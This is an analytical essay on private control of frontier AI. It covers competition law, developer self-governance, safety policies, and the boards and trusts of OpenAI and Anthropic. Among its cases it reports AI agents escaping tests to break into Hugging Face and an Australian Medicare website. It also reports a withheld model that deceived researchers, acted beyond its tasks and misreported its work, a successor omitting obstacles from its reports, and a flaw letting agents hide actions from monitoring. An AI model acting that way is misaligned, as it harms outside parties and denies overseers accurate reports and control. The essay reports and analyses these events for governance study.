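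The statement does not mention Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, argues that the decision strengthened Codex and made access to models a competitive weapon. Both explanations could be true. SpaceX had been training a model jointly with Cursor, so OpenAI had reason to worry about how its new customer might use the answers from OpenAI's models, and that worry is partly about competition.

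OpenAI never carried out the threat. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI extended access when the deadline came and announced a new agreement on 2 December. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models and gained Astra, while OpenAI got stronger protections on how its models and their output are used. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

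The reversal is hard to explain if OpenAI mainly wanted to weaken a competitor. It makes more sense if OpenAI was worried about misuse of its models, or was using the deadline to bargain. A cutoff would have done limited damage, because Cursor offered other companies' models and programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models by paying OpenAI directly. A sole owner of AGI could make the same threat to a customer with no alternative.

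### Are developers taking their customers' business?

The clearest case of a developer competing with its own customers is in programming tools, where OpenAI sold models to Cursor while also offering Codex. Large companies fear the same will happen to them. In June 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned against a world in which companies lose value to "a few models that eat everything they see" (IBTimes UK, *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future Where 'A Few Models Eat Everything'*).

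A month later he explained how this might happen. According to Nolan, he argued that businesses give AI developers knowledge as well as money, because their prompts and corrections teach the model how their work is done. A developer could then use that knowledge to compete with them. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, made a similar complaint, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly.

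Nolan notes that Microsoft and Palantir both sell products that they say will solve this problem. Javaid Sofi, writing in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, agrees that businesses should be able to switch between models. But he objects that Nadella's advice would steer their spending to Microsoft's cloud, and he wants customers to be able to switch clouds just as easily. A columnist in Hindustan Times' *AI wars* dismisses the complaints as attempts by established companies to protect their existing businesses.

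A developer could use what it learns about a customer's methods to take over the customer's business, even if the people warning about this are self-interested. Whether it can learn those methods depends on what data the contract lets it keep and use for training. The complaints Nolan reports are about what developers could do with that knowledge, and they include no example of a business that a developer has already taken over this way.

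### What competition law could handle

Many of these harms are familiar. A developer might buy a promising competitor, give its own products better access to its model than it gives other companies' products, or make it hard for customers to switch to another supplier. Authorities can block mergers, and Korinek and Vipra want them to also examine deals that work like mergers. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Common technical standards would make switching easier.

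A developer that sells its model can still distort competition by choosing who gets access. OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, an advantage over their competitors through early access to GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra suggest borrowing from the regulation of public utilities, which in America must charge similar customers the same price for similar service. Courts could also apply the essential facilities doctrine, which lets them make a monopolist give competitors in a neighbouring market access to something they need. In the EU, the Digital Markets Act could impose similar duties on the largest providers.

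Such rules would work best against a developer that already sells its model. If an owner has never offered its best model to anyone, it has no customers to treat unfairly, and a regulator has no market price to use as a guide. The regulator would first need to know that the model exists, and then decide who may use it, at what price and for how many hours. Korinek and Vipra propose giving outsiders quick access to the leading companies' most capable tools and requiring developers to share research results, but they acknowledge that this raises safety concerns.

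Regulators may also act too late. Korinek and Vipra warn that action after the fact often fails in digital markets, since nobody can take back a business secret once merging companies have shared it. An owner whose AI was also speeding up its research could get much further ahead of its rivals during an investigation.

### What would be new about a monopoly on skilled work?

An ordinary monopolist controls one product, and customers can spend their money on something else. Korinek and Vipra define AGI more broadly than OpenAI does, as the ability to do any intellectual task a person can do. They write that if developers achieve it, the market for AGI models "would be the entire economy".

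Human wages would at first limit what a sole owner could charge. Suppose an engineer costs $400 a day and AGI can do the same work for $10. Competition between several developers would push the price towards $10, and customers would keep most of the saving. A sole owner could charge $399 and keep almost all of the saving. If engineers then accepted $350 to keep their jobs, the owner could charge $349 and still make $339 a day.

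The high price would slow the replacement of workers, and so would any shortage of computing time. But as the owner added computing capacity, the prices set by this one company would hold down pay in many professions at once. If people stopped training for those professions, customers would eventually lose the human alternative that had limited the price.

Competition law could miss this because it usually examines one market at a time. An owner that kept AGI to itself might enter 200 industries and take 5% of each. That share is far below the level at which authorities normally worry about dominance, and merger rules would not apply to businesses the owner had built itself. American and European law generally allows a company to grow by offering something better or cheaper, as this owner would. An authority could treat AGI itself as the market, but without any sales it would have little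 to measure. The owner could also gain political power from other companies' dependence on it.

Competition law is also poorly suited to harms other than high prices and lost competition. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) studies how concentration affects human rights in the European Union. He argues that a company with enough market power practises "private governance", because its contract terms and technical choices work like rules that the people affected cannot negotiate. He considers the risk to rights greatest when people need a service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it makes decisions and have no effective way to challenge them.

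The Cursor case only partly meets these conditions. OpenAI made the decision alone, but it published its reasons and programmers had alternatives. If a sole owner of AGI cut off a hospital or a small business, the first two conditions would probably hold from the start, and the other two would depend on the owner's conduct and the law.

Marciniak's article reviews existing research, and much of its evidence concerns data centres and workplaces. He does not try to measure the total effect on rights, and he says that concentration does not by itself violate them. His conditions are therefore more useful for spotting a dangerous monopoly than for estimating how likely one is.

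He concludes that competition law is necessary but not sufficient. He wants authorities to examine chips, cloud services, models and distribution together, and public bodies to avoid AI systems they cannot supervise or replace. He also wants anyone materially affected by an AI-supported decision to be able to get reasons from an identifiable person and to appeal. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights does not guarantee this against a private developer, because it binds EU institutions and member states applying EU law. A business that lost its access to AGI would have to rely on a more specific law or a clause in its contract.

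## What do developers already decide on their own?

Frontier developers already make decisions that affect governments, hospitals and companies they have no contract with. They choose who may use a dangerous model, which safety rules to follow, when to slow down, and how much risk to impose on outsiders during testing. Each of these choices has a well-documented example from 2026, when several developers were competing and could watch one another.

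### Who may use a dangerous model?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most advanced model at the time, and gave it only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year and wanted to strengthen the defences of critical systems. The programme, Project Glasswing, began with nearly 50 partners, and Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic later invited about 150 more. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, later versions also went only to vetted organisations, and American export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5 for a period.

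Anthropic decided which defenders got access to the model first. A small bank outside the programme had no say in that decision and nobody to appeal to, though it may still have gained, because the partners could repair widely used software while criminals had no access to the model.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the announcement to how OpenAI publicised the dangers of GPT-2 in 2019 while withholding the model. The comparison is fair about the publicity but less convincing about the danger, because later tests of similar models, and one real break-in, showed that AI could seriously damage computer systems.

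OpenAI had to make a similar choice in the summer. It rates the dangers of its models under its own Preparedness Framework, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, a rating no earlier OpenAI model had received. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

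The company then divided access into tiers. Ordinary users would get a model that refuses dangerous requests, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* mentions a later programme to widen defensive use. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the previous flagship, but about one in twelve still succeeded. OpenAI also sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue (Fortune, 2026), so it had a financial interest in the product whose dangers it was judging.

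On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to ordinary subscribers, although it was also rated Critical and was better at attacking software. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports that in one internal test the model ran its own code on the target in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. None of the models tested broke into a fully protected target. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* says that OpenAI was now openly selling capabilities it had restricted to vetted security teams two weeks earlier.

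That overstates the change, because OpenAI also tightened the default limits. It acknowledged that these limits would obstruct some legitimate security research and make the new model less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cyber work. A researcher who relied on the old model could find the new one less helpful despite its greater capability, and OpenAI alone had decided what the limits would be.

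### Who writes the safety rules?

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for limiting catastrophic risks from its models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original version defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. If a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. PC Gamer quotes the promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

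On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work and risk reports with some external review. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Semafor quoted an executive who gave another reason, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

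Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers goals the company aspires to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi notes that Karnofsky wasn't at the company when it made those commitments, and asks how far Anthropic has broken its promises.

Karnofsky's position is reasonable up to a point. If Anthropic sincerely believes that pausing alone would leave the field to less careful companies, following the old rule would make little sense as a way to protect the public. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause is most valuable to outsiders when the company has the most to lose by pausing. Anyone who had relied on the pledge, such as an employee who joined because of it, had no vote on whether to remove it.

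The decision also affected more than one company. According to GovAI, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had built on them. Anthropic could still rewrite its own policy whenever it liked, and by July it had already reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

### Who sets the pace?

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down while their competitors carried on, even though Anthropic's change of policy earlier that year might suggest that no developer would.

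| Decision | Reason the company gave | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some frontier training in the summer | The Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks, with one large run on hold until 28 August |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models in September | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days |
| OpenAI drops the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its instructions | A replacement followed on 17 November |
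| Anthropic moves training of its next model from November to January | Higher safety and security standards, with no incident behind the delay | At least six weeks |

These pauses were short but not trivial. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive sets out what he wants from legislation and what his company is doing voluntarily. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers six weeks substantial when leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. A company gives something up when it delays a model and reassigns senior engineers, so these actions are better evidence of restraint than a statement of principle.

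But OpenAI, which had paused training, also decided when it was safe to resume. In September it tested its repairs by having teams of its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks unaided) try to escape their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It told the public on 23 October.

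The day before, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but the two evaluators had not verified this.

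The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows how little outsiders can learn about such a decision. OpenAI said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. The second account sounds worse, but both could describe the same tests.

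Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came after work on stronger safeguards. But Infobae reports, citing OpenAI's own safety document, that when GPT-6.2 Astra reported on its work, it omitted obstacles it had met more often than GPT-6 Astra did. This resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model may still have been much better than the cancelled one, but nobody outside OpenAI can compare them, because the company never released GPT-6.1 Astra.

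### Who bears the risk when a test goes wrong?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its unreleased models could attack software, with weaker safeguards than in its public products. AI agents in the test got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data, as well as credentials for the company's internal messaging. They also copied some private test data into a public collection.

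OpenAI's customers lost no data and its products kept working. Outside OpenAI, the test harmed Hugging Face and others who had never agreed to take part. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also entered other companies' systems.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without help from OpenAI, which did not link it to its own agents until 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI realised it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

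In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents getting forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp its significance, and the tests resumed. To its credit, OpenAI published these facts itself. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate only the period from 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis was independent, but OpenAI had chosen a period that excluded the missed warnings of May and June.

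While reviewing its records after this incident, OpenAI found that an agent researching medical spending had earlier broken into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and messages that the government later released.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Who learned of the Medicare breach |
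|---|---|
| 19 June | Nobody, as far as is known, when the agent broke in |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team, which recorded it internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff, who saw the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The country's signals intelligence agency; staff took the website offline |
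| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |

The breach went unreported for 83 days. OpenAI knew about it for at least the last 29 of those days, but the Australian government did not. The government then took another nine days to inform the prime minister's office, so OpenAI was not responsible for the whole delay. An official at Services Australia also wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without the agency's consent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about it in late September.

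OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. The agent did retrieve non-public data, and the website stayed open to the same kind of attack until 15 September. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. According to *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age), he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

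OpenAI went public within about a day of linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had already announced. In the Medicare case, which only OpenAI knew about, it waited about four weeks before telling even the victim. Two cases don't establish a pattern, and by then OpenAI was searching through billions of agent runs. Its practice has since improved. Kwon said it had told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, and by October it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

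### Is it good that companies make these decisions?

Companies can act fast. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, the day after it concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6.1 Astra. Few legislatures could have understood the test results by then, let alone debated them. Developers also know their models better than anyone else and can examine records that outsiders have never seen. They have sometimes used this knowledge to hold back when no law required it, as Anthropic did with Mythos and OpenAI with Astra.

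Restraint can have selfish motives too. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by thezvi, recounts a debate in which the critic Nathan Calvin cites the dropped pledge and Anthropic's heavy spending on faster AI research as reasons to distrust the company. Amodei responds with a list of costly choices, including the delay of Mythos, and concedes that a sceptic could find an ulterior motive for each. Thezvi agrees that the choices were costly but thinks that in several cases other considerations left Anthropic little choice. The same decision can protect both the public and a company's reputation, so arguing about the company's sincerity rarely settles much.

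The objection that nobody gave these companies a mandate doesn't depend on their motives. A customer who dislikes OpenAI's rules can often go elsewhere, but Hugging Face could not opt out of a test it had never heard of. An organisation that Anthropic leaves out of Glasswing also cannot appeal to anyone with the power to overrule the company. The developers also choose much of the evidence that others use to judge them. OpenAI wrote the scale it used to rate Astra and set the dates for the outside investigation into its own accident.

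Letting a company decide for itself is easiest to justify when it has to stop something dangerous quickly, because waiting for permission to pause would be absurd. It is much harder to justify when the company has already harmed someone else. Hugging Face and Australia needed prompt notice, and giving it required little technical judgement. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon says OpenAI had been trying to work out a standard for its own "voluntary actions" and would support a mandatory one.

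### Are five decision-makers safer than one?

If several developers can each release a dangerous model, the most optimistic of them may decide for everyone. When people who all want the common good can each take a step that affects the others, and each relies on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best for the group. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

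If four of five developers think a model is too dangerous to release and the fifth disagrees, the fifth can release it anyway, despite being the one most likely to have underestimated the danger. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may have overpaid, since everyone else valued the item less.

Suppose that n developers each have a harmful model, and that each wrongly releases it with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others. Each holds back with a probability of 0.9, so

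P(at least one releases the harmful model) = 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

Now suppose the model is useful and each developer wrongly withholds it with a probability of 0.1. The public goes without it only if all of them make this mistake, so

P(nobody releases the useful model) = 0.1ⁿ.

| Number of developers | A harmful model gets out | The public goes without a useful model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
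| 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

A single developer would therefore release fewer harmful models than several developers would, but also withhold more useful ones. Which matters more depends on how common harmful models are and how much damage they do. If 100 of 1,000 possible models are harmful, one developer would release about 10 of them and withhold 90 of the 900 useful ones. Five developers would release about 41 harmful models and withhold almost none of the useful ones. Having one developer prevents 31 harmful releases but loses 90 useful models, so it is better only if a harmful release does at least about three times as much damage as a useful model does good. That seems unlikely for a better writing assistant but easy to believe for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

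The same reasoning applies to accidents. If five companies each test dangerous models with reduced safeguards, there are five chances of another Hugging Face incident.

These figures make a sole developer look safer than it is, because they cover only effects on the public. A company that withholds a model from everyone else can still benefit from using it internally. The theory also assumes that everyone wants the common good. A sole developer avoids the unilateralist's curse, but this doesn't protect the public if the developer's aims are selfish.

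Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people in this position from acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. The principle also suits some decisions better than others. A company that published a warning about a danger its competitors preferred to keep quiet would be acting unilaterally, and the public would probably welcome the warning.

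### Why developers' mistakes are not independent

The 41% figure is correct only if the developers make mistakes independently. In practice they use similar tests and read the same research, so they may all overlook the same danger. If all five always made the same mistakes, they would behave like one developer, and both probabilities would be 10%. If they share only some mistakes, they are less likely to release a harmful model than the table suggests, but more likely to leave the public without a useful one.

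Competition pushes the first of these figures back up, because a developer that expects its rivals to release may decide that waiting is pointless. If that pressure doubled each developer's chance of a wrongful release to 20%, and they still decided independently, the chance of at least one wrongful release would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Restraint can also spread, as it did when other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's.

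Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge makes some sense in this model. If one of five developers is certain to hold back, the chance that someone releases a harmful model falls only from 41% to 34%, because the other four still can. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow development alone without regulation. A sole developer far ahead of everyone else could not use this excuse, because its pause would stop the frontier from advancing for a while.

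Developers also reach the same capability at different times. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon match the ones behind the Hugging Face attack. Holding back a dangerous model may therefore give people only months to prepare, and wrongly holding back a useful one may deprive the public of it for about as long. A sole developer would have no rival to release a comparable model, so the effects of either decision could last as long as its lead.

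## What restrains a developer from abusing its position?

To restrain a developer, someone must be able to find out in time what it is doing, say no, and keep their position afterward. A director's veto is little use if the chief executive can hide a project from the board or replace the director. The possible restraints on a frontier developer are its board and owners, the law, its employees, and any refusals it has trained into the model.

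### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's for-profit business, and that November it dismissed Altman, reportedly in part over safety. After nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the board reinstated him, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former directors later testified that Altman had misled them. If he did, the board had too little information before it acted. It also could not use its main power, dismissing the chief executive, and remain intact.

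In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns only about a quarter of the shares, but it appoints every director, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions.

But it is unclear who would use it against the company. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whom Gioino interviewed, points out that Altman selected the company's current board and that nearly every Foundation director also sits on it. A Foundation director who wanted to overrule the company would usually be overruling a board they belonged to.

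State attorneys general are a more independent check, because OpenAI cannot dismiss them. They require the Foundation to focus on safety and security. Fried suspects that OpenAI might ask them to relax the 2025 agreement if its structure put off investors in a share offering, but they could refuse.

Elon Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI before a federal jury on 18 May 2026. The case put emails and testimony on the public record that outsiders would otherwise not have seen, but it gave no one new power over OpenAI. The public could never count on a lawsuit by the owner of a competing AI company as a safeguard.

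### Can guardians do more harm than good?

Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter think that strong guardians of a company's mission can defeat their own purpose. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to stop Ben & Jerry's Israeli licensee from selling the ice cream. Their decision led to boycotts and lawsuits, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls, which was what the directors had wanted to prevent.

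Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed and the directors who distrusted him left. Fried therefore prefers guardians whom investors can remove, because such guardians will avoid going too far.

This is a sensible worry for an investor, but guardians who back down whenever investors object strongly can stop only the abuses that investors would also dislike. An owner that used AGI to take over other industries might make its investors very rich. The evidence is also thin, since Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have had such guardians, the third being Anthropic.

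### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November 2026, is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, calls the company's governance structure "novel". Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance the company's public purpose with profit, so a member of the public whom the company harms cannot bring such a suit.

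The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep Anthropic to its purpose. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and they elect their own successors. According to the prospectus, votes and profits are divided among five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
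| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the other three directors | No |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | At most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |

The trust and the founders can therefore fill the whole board between them. Public shareholders cannot change the result "regardless of how they vote", according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

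The trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The trust lost that majority in practice a month later, when another of its directors resigned. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, shows that the seat was still empty in early October. During those months, the trust's directors held three of the six filled seats, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break most ties on a board that the trust was meant to control. The trust could have regained its majority by filling the seat.

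NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that even with all four seats, the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. It would have to persuade its directors to do so, or replace them with others who would. That could work for a slow conflict over strategy, but it would be much less useful if a chief executive misused a model over a weekend.

It is also unclear what the trust can see. According to loops, Anthropic must notify it before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. If the company used the model itself, that would not be a transfer. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can also block major decisions, but that Anthropic had not disclosed the terms.

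The four current trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat is empty. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They may be well suited to judging whether a company is acquiring too much power, which is as much a political question as a technical one. They would depend heavily on other people's explanations to judge whether a model is safe.

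### Who can remove the trust?

In June 2026, before the prospectus was public, Fried described a "kill switch" that let a supermajority of Anthropic's investors end the trust and remove the directors it had chosen. loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation, which does not let anyone convert the trust's share without the trust's consent. loops concluded that the power must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

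On thezvi's reading of the October prospectus, the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees support them. Employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, which should favour those who care about more than their own wealth. But the employees work for the same leaders the trust is meant to check.

Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote but a much smaller financial stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the revised prospectus lists about 1.7 billion Class A shares for them together, including some options. That is roughly 10% of the company, and each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Their share of the vote doesn't shrink when they give shares away or when Anthropic issues new ones.

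Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. If they cannot reach a majority, the share follows the split among Class A voters. The arrangement ends once fewer than three founders have remained members for 90 days.

Requiring four people to agree is safer than relying on one, if they think independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each founder has a 20% chance of supporting an abuse of power. The chance that at least four of the seven support it is

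P(4 or more of 7) = Σ C(7, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁷⁻ᵏ for k = 4 to 7 ≈ 3%.

The chance of abuse would be 20% with a single founder in control, and the same with all seven if they always agreed. The founders left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since, so they probably share many opinions and blind spots. They also vote only on shareholder matters, while the chief executive runs the company day to day.

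The trust becomes more important when the founders leave. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the board will then split into three groups with three-year terms, a structure that companies once used against hostile takeovers. A buyer would need at least two annual elections to replace most directors. Until the founders leave, they have influence where an outsider might expect independence. Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from the requirement for an independent nominating committee because the trust controls most board seats, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

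### Would Anthropic's structure survive commercial pressure?

On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The prospectus is more guarded. According to thezvi, Anthropic makes clear in it that it will not slow frontier AI development on its own, and claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

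These positions are compatible if Amodei meant that Anthropic would hold back an unsafe model but would not slow down in general. In that case, the restraint depends on who decides that a model is unsafe. Anthropic gave the board's safety and risk committee to two directors whom the trust elected, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. That is better than leaving the decision to the founders, though both men rely on company staff for information.

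Anthropic is under heavy financial pressure. *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026) gives figures that put its third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. But Anthropic also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering, so it could afford to delay a model for months, though probably not to pause for several years.

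Investors cannot vote to force the company to move faster, but they can sell their shares. That would make it harder for the company to raise money, and employees who are paid partly in stock would lose money.

### Founders and parent companies elsewhere

Other developers have simpler checks. Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts the power SpaceX's share offering gave him with Anthropic's plan, which spreads power among seven people. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where Google's two founders have most of the votes. Hassabis's attempt to put a separate panel in charge of AGI shows that even the head of a laboratory may have little power over its parent company.

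None of these owners needs to persuade a trust or a foundation before making a decision. They can choose to be more cautious than their investors would like, but nobody inside the company can force them to be.

Investors rarely punish founder control. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in America had more than one class of shares. Lichtenberg cites data on technology companies that have gone public from 1980 onwards. In the three years after listing, those with more than one class did about 19 percentage points better than similar stocks, and those with a single class did 2.4 points worse. This gives investors little reason to insist on a vote, although it does not show that founder control caused the difference.

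Meta's record suggests that a legal claim can succeed where shareholders fail. Activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, but the company resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle legal claims over the issue.

### What does the law require?

American state laws mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest rules to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours.

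SB 53 covers internal deployment. The developer's plan must address catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of those risks. These summaries give officials some information about models the public has never heard of, although the developer makes the assessments itself.

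But no official can use SB 53 to order a developer to stop using a model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out much of what people fear from a private owner of AGI. It covers an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as biological weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. If an obedient model helped its owner make a government dependent on the company, that might never meet the definition.

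New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar safety plans from large developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The shorter deadline would matter in a case like the Medicare breach, which OpenAI took weeks to report, if the breach met the law's definition of an incident.

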